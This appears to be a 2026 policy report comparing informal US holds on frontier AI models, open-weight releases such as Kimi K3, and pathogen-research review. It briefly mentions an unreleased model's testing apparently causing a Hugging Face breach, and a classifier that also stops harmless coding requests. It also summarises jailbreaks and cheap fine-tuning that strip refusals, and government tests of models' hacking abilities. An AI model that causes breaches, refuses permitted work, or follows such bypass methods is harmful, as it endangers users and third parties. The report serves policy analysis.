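President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on June 2. Section 3, which deals with AI models that are good at hacking, gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark for testing models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models meet that threshold.

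Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model met the definition, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to those partners, not to the public. The order does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long early access can last, so a model could in principle stay with those partners indefinitely. According to press reports that Just Security cites, officials had planned a 90-day window and shortened it to reassure the industry.

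Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This limits only the powers that someone might read into section 3. Section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal authority intact, so the Commerce Department could use export law ten days later without breaching the order. Section 5 also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue to enforce section 3(c).

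### Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5, which blocks many requests related to hacking, to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that before the launch, US officials, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

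Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter, signed by Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a license before sharing either model with a foreigner in any country, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department's Bureau of Industry and Security to notify a particular person that specific exports need a license.

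Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is-informed" letter. Commerce had sent these letters fairly regularly to American companies that exported chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

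Anthropic confirmed that the order covered its own foreign employees, so a Canadian engineer who had helped build Fable 5 in San Francisco could no longer use it. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

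According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic had a strong interest in the result, because it ran these tests while its best product was off the market. But it also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier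 models, judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extremely strong.

The government's concern about hacking was probably real, because soon after its demand to Anthropic it made a similar one to OpenAI, which had signed a contract with the Pentagon. Some observers still suspected a political motive, and the government's quarrel with Anthropic may have affected how officials acted on the concern. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Anthropic also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

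The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 it approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. On July 1, after 19 days, Anthropic restored Fable 5.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests, which it passes to an older model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw, listed other conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones.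 Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or if circumstances changed.

It is hard to tell which of these steps mattered most. When the controls ended, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances were behind the decision.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on June 26 but instead offered it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI proposed customers and the government gave feedback.

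Two offices that advise the president, one on cybersecurity and the other on science and technology, asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, but the government did not invoke a statute. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* attributes its account of the request to The Information, a technology news site. The article also reports, citing unnamed sources, that Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without the government's approval. OpenAI called its decision voluntary. If the call happened as reported, OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would bring an order like the one Anthropic received.

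The concern was again hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had improved most at finding and exploiting software flaws. When OpenAI tested it on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an exploit but could not finish one, so OpenAI placed the model below the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework.

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the end of the restrictions. Late on July 7, OpenAI announced the general release, which took place on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. The same article quotes the head of a software company who had been testing GPT-5.6 for months, so some outsiders had used the model long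 before the government began to approve customers.

### Training and internal use during the holds

According to Anthropic, the export order restricted foreigners' access to two finished models. It did not mention training, and American employees could lawfully keep using the models. Anthropic did not announce whether they did, and it reported no pause in training. Some staff must have kept working with Fable 5, because the company trained the new classifier and compared Fable with other models during the hold.

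The order could still have slowed research. If a third of a laboratory's researchers lost a tool that had doubled their output, its total output would fall by a sixth. The real loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic's foreign staff could still use its older models. An ordinary market-entry gate would not have this effect, because it does not restrict a developer's own staff.

OpenAI continued to test unreleased models. The ExploitGym tests that led to the Hugging Face breach were running on the day GPT-5.6's limited launch began and again on the day before its general release. Officials helped decide which customers could have GPT-5.6, but they had no say over the unreleased research model that would soon cause the most harm.

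### The framework nobody may read

The administration finished its framework around the August 1 deadline. On August 4 it went through the document in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Even they could not scan or photograph the final text, and in September they were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026).

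Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither. It excludes open models. Officials from several agencies review the models and prefer to receive them when they are nearly ready for release. A month later, one participant told Axios that the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean". Participants also said they still didn't know how to engage the government or who would review their models.

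During the 30-day review, "employees would be limited from accessing models", according to Axios, and detailed logs would be kept of everyone who used them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean that a developer's own staff might have to stop or reduce their use of the model. That would be a major change, since most proposals for government review don't restrict internal use. But the limits may instead be meant for people handling the government's copy, because the executive order calls for protections against insider risk and intellectual property theft when the government has access. The published order does not settle which reading is correct.

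Several groups have tried to get the framework released. More than 25 organizations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The article adds that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces some of these pages. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but by early November the administration had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

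This secrecy makes it hard to find out how many reviews have taken place since, or how long they took. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Forlini does not say how long that review took, and it came before the framework was complete. The two holds, which lasted 19 and 13 days, are therefore the best available guide to how long government involvement can delay a model, although neither was a review under the finished framework.

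### Is it licensing?

A de facto gate is government control over model releases that works like a permit although no law requires one. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now has such a gate. The center calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, because every other developer saw from the export order what might happen if they refused. It also worries about favoritism, and gives the hypothetical example of a president who makes one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and shuts out the other party's.

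The libertarian Cato Institute agrees that this is licensing in disguise. Cato also opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but thinks the informal version may be worse because an established agency must decide on technical grounds, explain its decisions and allow appeals. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has also described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

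After Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a green light, a White House official disputed this, citing section 3(c) of the executive order. The official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

This seems right as a statement of the law on GPT-5.6, but it is less convincing as a description of what happened. A week earlier, Lutnick had written in a post quoted by Fox Business that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A company can also be free to refuse a request and still expect that refusing would hurt it more than waiting would. Anthropic reportedly turned down a request to withdraw Fable, and its model left the market anyway, while OpenAI accepted a similar request and lost 13 days.

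OpenAI accepted the process for GPT-5.6 as the quickest way to a wide release, but opposed making it the "long-term default". Altman disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to the trade publication teiss, but did not object to safety testing. Anthropic protested the export order but went further than OpenAI in supporting regulation. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it has since proposed binding tests.

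The legal basis for the Fable order is also doubtful. People who use Fable 5 over the internet receive its answers, but the weights stay on the company's servers. Export rules restrict the "release" of controlled technology, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review considers whether each answer might count as a release. It objects that Lutnick's letter targeted the models, not particular answers, and that the department has said potential access is not a release. Tech Policy Press also calls the government's authority unsettled. Anthropic complied, and the controls lasted only 18 days, so the episode did little to resolve the question. A company that challenged a similar order might win, so such orders are a weaker check than a statute would provide.

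### Compared with a statutory permit

The Fable order has several elements of a permit as Biber and Ruhl define it. An agency used a power it traced to a statute, and Anthropic needed a license to do something otherwise illegal. But the license requirement covered only access by foreigners, so Anthropic could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans if it had been able to identify them. The request to OpenAI lacked the most basic element of a permit, because no statute prohibited the release of GPT-5.6.

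The table compares the two holds with the approval of a new drug.

| | New drug | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Proof that the drug is safe and works | None | None |
| Reasons given to the company | A list of defects in the application | Verbal evidence of a jailbreak | Security concerns, raised in private talks |
| Deadline for officials | 180 days, unless both sides extend it | None | None |
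| How the company could respond | Request a hearing | Negotiate | Negotiate |
| If officials do nothing | Sale remains illegal | Foreign access remains illegal | Release remains legal, but might provoke an order |

The informal approach has some advantages. Both holds ended in less than three weeks, while the FDA has six months to decide on a drug. Nobody yet has reliable measures of catastrophic risk, so a statute written today might set the wrong criteria. Some of the tests may also need to stay classified, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. But the government could protect its tests and still tell a developer privately, in writing, why its model had failed. According to Anthropic, the government didn't do this on June 12.

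Secret criteria also make approval regulation much less useful. A drug company runs expensive trials because it knows which results the FDA needs. An AI developer cannot prepare for a standard it has never seen, and may respond by delaying its models instead of testing them better. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, predicts that unexplained export controls will make companies "slow-walk new models", according to Tom's Hardware. So far the effect on testing looks more favorable. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for their research. But Anthropic made these promises in a single negotiation, and they don't bind its competitors.

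Pre-release testing would not necessarily have prevented the dispute over Fable 5. The government helped test the safeguards before the launch, but intervened three days afterward when it learned of a technique that another company had found. A statutory permit would have the same problem, because outsiders will keep finding jailbreaks after approval. The law would need a rule for deciding which jailbreaks are serious enough to justify a recall. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The technique in the Amazon report would presumably score low on ability unlocked if weaker models can do the same things without it.

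### Whether a queue could form

Under the executive order, slow officials cannot formally delay a release. The government gets access for up to 30 days, after which the developer may proceed whether or not testing is finished. This resembles the rule for drug trials, which may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. But a drug company can rely on the FDA's silence, while an AI developer that has heard nothing by day 30 may prefer to wait for informal approval. Once developers start waiting, a queue can form.

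There are few applicants. In May the government signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. If each of the five submitted a model every two and a half months, the interval between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the government would receive two models a month. One team that spent 30 days on each would have 12 models waiting after a year, and the next to arrive would wait another year. A second team would prevent the queue.

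It is uncertain whether the government could staff a second team. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and does not make clear what resources will be available for some of the technical work, including the benchmark. The FDA can charge manufacturers fees to pay for reviewers. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far helped by lending experts, which saves money but makes the reviewers more dependent on the companies they review.

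A backlog does not appear to have caused either hold. The two holds overlapped for several days, with no sign that one model had to wait for the other. The time went into negotiations, further testing and, in Anthropic's case, a new safeguard. More reviewers might have shortened the testing but would not have settled what the government wanted.

If a queue did form, it would mainly hold back sales and early access for trusted partners. Some of those partners are companies that would use the models to find and fix flaws in their own software, so delay would harm security as well as sales. The time horizon of the best public models grows by about 9 percent in 13 days and 13 percent in 19 days at the doubling time METR measured in November, so a model delayed that long would still be close to the frontier. A wait of many months would also reduce the revenue the developer could spend on computing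 power for research.

The effect on research would be more direct if the framework does restrict a developer's own staff. A company that takes six months to build each model, and needs each one to build the next, would complete six generations in three years. If it couldn't use each model during a 30-day review, it would complete about five. The company could reduce the effect by submitting each model after its researchers had used it for months, which is reportedly when officials want to receive models.

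A queue would also hold back only developers that keep their weights private, because the framework would not cover a developer that published its weights, even if its model could hack as well as the models under review.

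## Open-weight models: release that cannot be undone

On July 27, 2026, 18 days after GPT-5.6 became generally available, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download. The American government, which had just helped decide which customers could get access to GPT-5.6, had no say in this release.

### The release of Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* presents it as the first open model of about that size. The company offered K3 as a hosted service from July 16 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) lists the download size as 1.56 terabytes.

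Moonshot wrote its own license for K3. The license for an earlier model, K2, required only that very large products display the model's name. Under K3's stricter terms, a company that sells access to AI models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. This gives Moonshot some control over its largest resellers, but a license is unlikely to deter someone who wants to use K3 for a crime.

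K3 spread quickly. Within 30 minutes of its release, it had more than 4,000 likes and led the list of trending models on Hugging Face, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, *刚刚Kimi K3开源！*). The hosting companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks announced support for it the same day, and Huawei announced support on its Ascend chips. In October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot published the new model's weights on November 4.

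### What government testers found

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, tested K3's hacking ability during the 11 days when it was available only as a hosted service. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before the weights were released. Governments can therefore test an open model before its weights are public if the developer releases it in stages. But neither body could have stopped Moonshot from releasing the weights, whatever the tests had shown.

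In one test, K3 tried to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 scored 32 percent overall, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking a month earlier.

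The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into completely. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven out of ten. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks would usually be harder to attack.

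K3 was clearly behind, but the difference for an ordinary attacker is smaller than these figures suggest. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but paying customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards blocked none of its attempts at the attacks.

### What a regulator loses

According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug approval works partly because the regulator can identify the company responsible for each product. K3 had several sellers on its first day, and anyone with enough hardware can run it without a seller. Carpenter and Ezell mention that some people similarly grow cannabis to treat themselves, but most patients cannot make their own medicines.

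The regulator also loses the power to recall a model. Carpenter and Ezell observe that FDA approval is reversible in practice because the agency can take a drug off the market. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for every customer within hours of a government letter. Hadley points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that no developer can do that with published weights. A ban on K3 could make using the model illegal, but it would not delete existing copies.

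Later changes to open-weight models also escape review. When a hospital's X-ray software changes, one company is responsible for testing the new version. But anyone can retrain K3 without telling Moonshot, so even an honest and careful developer cannot report how others have changed its model.

American and European regulators have little power over a Beijing publisher such as Moonshot. The rules that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic cover exports from the United States, not imports. China does have authority over Moonshot, and in October it proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If the final rules treated publishing weights as an export, China could stop a release that the United States could not.

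### Whether safeguards survive

Fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an experiment on Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, in which researchers showed that about $500 of fine-tuning could remove these refusals. If that figure is typical, anyone who can afford the computers to run a model of this size can also afford to remove its refusals.

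Hosted models have the same weakness when the company lets customers fine-tune them. *Illusory Safety* (2025), by the research organization FAR.AI, found that fine-tuning could make models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one from DeepSeek, comply with harmful requests. But a company that hosts its model can screen customers' training data or stop offering fine-tuning.

An attacker may not need to modify the model. Five days after K3.1 Pro's weights came out, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests when they asked directly. It complied with up to 99.4 percent when they used a simple technique that works unchanged across requests. Jailbreaks of closed models are also common, but Anthropic could train a classifier to block the one that Amazon's researchers found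 in Fable 5. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that nobody can patch the copies of an open model, so a bypass that works today will work on them indefinitely.

Removing dangerous material from the training data should be more durable, because the model never learns it. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro, leaving out data related to hacking. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5 percent. The filtering had a modest effect, and K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than K3. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new version presumably kept what K3 already knew. Someone who wants the missing skills can also train either model on hacking data.

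Safeguards that better resist tampering may be possible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) is optimistic about research on them, but says that enough tampering will defeat any safeguard in an open model. It also notes that companies currently have little incentive to develop better safeguards. A regulator reviewing an open model should therefore test it with its safeguards removed, since some users will have it in that form.

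### How far open models trail

The latest estimate, dated December 3, 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index that combines several tests into one score. For each major open model, the lag is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public.

By this measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The lag then grows until a better open model appears. On December 3, K3.1 Pro still led the open models, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

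Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months using METR's data on task length. CAISI estimated in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag for open models at six to seven months on hacking.

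The gap also varies greatly between tasks. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. But *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that on a test of finding errors in mathematical papers, GPT-6 Astra found 77.4 percent of them, the best open model 51.5 percent and K3 48.8. Six open models together found fewer errors than GPT-6 Astra alone. A regulator concerned about one dangerous ability needs to know how far open models lag on that ability, because the average lag could be wrong by months.

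### What a hold on a closed model achieves

Suppose a closed model is ready for release on January 1, and an open model with the same ability will appear six months later, on July 1. If the government holds the closed model for one month, people get wide access to the ability a month late, on February 1. If it holds the model for eight months, people get access on July 1 through the open model, and the last two months of the hold don't delay access any further. The delay in access equals the length of the hold or the open model's lag behind the closed one, whichever is shorter.

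| Length of hold on the closed model | Delay if open models are 64 days behind | Delay if they are six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days (Claude Fable 5) | 19 days | 19 days |
| 30 days (US executive order) | 30 days | 30 days |
| 90 days (the period US officials first planned) | 64 days | 90 days |
| 180 days (statutory period for a drug decision) | 64 days | 180 days |
| 10 months | 64 days | 6 months |

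Both American holds in 2026 were short enough to have their full effect, and both concerned hacking, where the lag is longer than average. A government could use such a delay to let software companies find and fix flaws in their products before attackers had the same tools, provided those companies got early access.

The calculation assumes that open developers make progress independently, but they may learn from closed models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, has said that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to build K3. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3, which left little time for distillation. But if an open developer needed to copy a closed model, a hold on the closed model would delay both. The open version in the example would then arrive six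 months after the hold ended, so the hold would keep its effect however long it lasted.

### The value of reviewing first

A domestic permit requirement looks weak if a foreign company can give away a similar model. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, the Chinese model K3.1 Pro had been free to download for almost four weeks and scored higher on Raschka's index. If an American regulator had blocked Ergo, anyone who wanted to use a capable model without supervision could have used K3.1 Pro. Blocking Ergo would have held back an American developer and done little for safety, unless Ergo was better at something dangerous.

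Yet a mistake costs more when nobody can correct it. Suppose a model has an undetected flaw that lets criminals do $10 million of damage a month. If the developer hosts the model and fixes the flaw after a month, the loss is $10 million. If the weights are public and criminals use them for two years, the loss is $240 million, so finding the flaw before release would save 24 times as much. The difference would be smaller if potential victims improved their defenses, or if criminals would have switched to another model anyway.

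These arguments are compatible if the review focuses on the first open model to reach a dangerous ability. Refusing that model might delay open access to the ability for months, while refusing a second would do little because the ability would already be freely available. Moonshot has a weaker rule, under which it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". An open model that only matched the best closed one would satisfy that rule, even though it would give the ability to people whom the closed model's safeguards had stopped.

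The benefits of open weights are as permanent as the risks. Wallstreetcn quotes the founder of an American AI company who urged people to download K3, calling it a "local Fable 5" that nobody could take away. The government's hold on the real Fable 5 had ended less than four weeks earlier. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the July breach when hosted models refused. Moonshot argues that open models let more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A regulator deciding whether to refuse an open model would have to weigh the loss of these benefits.

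### Open models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act relaxes some duties for open models, but not for the most powerful ones. The developer of a general-purpose model normally has to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 lifts both duties if the developer publishes the weights and details of the model's architecture and use under a free and open-source license. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

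This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must still meet the duties on serious risks and incidents even if they publish the weights. K3 probably belongs in this category. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens to train K2, a much smaller model.

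K3 might not qualify for the exemption even if it were smaller. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a license is not free and open-source if it requires some commercial users to get a separate license, as K3's does for large resellers.

The Act requires no approval before publication, and a recall order from the Commission works only if the developer can carry it out. The guidelines also exempt most people who modify a model from a developer's duties, which apply only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing K3's refusals for a few hundred dollars would take far less than that.

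### Chips, hosts and large buyers

Publishing the weights does not give everyone the means to run them. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* (问舟, 2026) notes that even a compressed copy of K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed weights alone would need 18 of them. Most people will therefore rent the hardware or use a hosting company, which a regulator can find.

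Just Security argues that the Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting certain Chinese models under its powers over foreign technology, which the department used in 2024 to ban the Russian antivirus software Kaspersky. The same article argues that an outright ban on the models would fail. Mozilla reports that the US government considered such a ban in the summer and decided against it. A rule for hosts would stop casual misuse and give hosts a duty to monitor customers, but it would not reach foreign hosts, or criminal groups and governments with their own data centers.

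Drug law suggests another way to make hosts responsible. The company that submits a drug application answers to the FDA, even if another company discovered the drug. A law could likewise require each host to show that the open models it offers meet a safety standard. Hosts do little of this now. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly said it tested a particular Chinese model, and Microsoft's documentation now leaves customers to evaluate such models.

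Large buyers could demand tests without any new law. Just Security recommends that the government publish standards, which cloud companies and big customers could adopt first and federal contracts could later require. It estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing program at CAISI, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. Buyers' testing requirements would mainly protect the buyers, for instance from a model that writes insecure code, because an attacker doesn't need a government contract to use a model.

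Control over chips affects future models more than published ones. Kratsios has said that Moonshot obtained advanced chips directly and through data centers in Thailand. Just Security favors tighter export controls to make the next Chinese model harder to build. But Huawei supported K3 on its own chips from the day it was released, so American controls would probably limit the number of users in China without preventing use.

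American developers of open models are easier to regulate than Moonshot, but officials mostly left them out of the preview of the voluntary framework. Stan reports that the coalition that asked the White House to publish the framework argues that the secrecy strengthens the biggest laboratories. The complaint has merit even though the framework doesn't cover open models, because an American company could follow Moonshot's example and sell access to a model for 11 days before publishing the weights. The company would need to know whether the model counted as closed during that period and whether officials expected to review it first.

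## Dangerous pathogen research: approval before the experiment

A virus that escapes from a laboratory is as hard to recall as published model weights, and it can do harm even if nothing has been sold. The United States therefore reviews some experiments before they begin. Like the FDA's review before human drug trials, this oversight covers research rather than sales, but most of it applies only to research the government funds.

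### Harm without a product

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an organism to give it a new or stronger trait. A small part of this research could help a pathogen spread more easily among people or cause more severe illness. Scientists do this work to learn which natural changes might start a pandemic. In 2012, for example, two studies showed that an altered bird flu virus could spread between mammals.

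GAO, the office that audits federal programs for Congress, describes in *High Risk Research* (2026) how a laboratory worker could catch the altered pathogen and infect others, a thief could release it, or a hostile group could use the published methods to make a weapon. Even expert laboratories make mistakes. In June 2014, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed. A month later, FDA researchers found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. Neither lapse involved gain-of-function research, but the same kinds of error could release an altered pathogen.

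GAO's literature review found no outbreak that had definitely resulted from this research. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, one said such work had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", and another thought a laboratory accident was one of several plausible causes. Four of the eight thought the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments, and the other four disagreed.

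### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

In October 2014 the government stopped funding experiments it expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, identified 21 affected projects. The pause lasted until 2017, while officials and their advisers worked out how to review such research.

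The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, then introduced a review framework. An HHS agency had to refer a proposal to a departmental group if it wanted to fund the project and "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The group weighed the risks and benefits and asked whether a safer method could answer the same question. Its advice was not binding, so the agency decided whether to fund the project. The framework excluded surveillance, vaccine development and production, and pathogens found in nature.

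By September 2022 the group had reviewed only three proposals, all on influenza. Two were projects that the government had paused in 2014, and the group cleared them in 2018.

In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy for all federally funded research. It required special review for more studies, though it was narrower than a draft from the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes how universities prepared procedures for it. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but an executive order that month called for a replacement and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

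### The rules in late 2026

The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on July 20. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and reviving an extinct pathogen.

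Work that might lead to one of these outcomes needs review. The scientist in charge must state in writing whether the project qualifies, and the university must certify the answer. If it might qualify, the scientist and a university committee of at least five experts analyze its risks and benefits and write a plan that changes the experiment, if necessary, to avoid the banned outcomes. A new independent board examines the plan to check that the project falls outside the ban, and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The funding agency then decides.

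After approval, a scientist who finds that a project may have crossed into banned research must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences funds for up to five years.

Purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, is generally exempt. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent in a laboratory.

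A separate system, the Federal Select Agent Program, comes closer to a permit as Biber and Ruhl define it. By law, a laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers listed pathogens, such as the Ebola virus, even if it receives no federal money. Inspectors review its safety and security plans, and its researchers undergo background checks.

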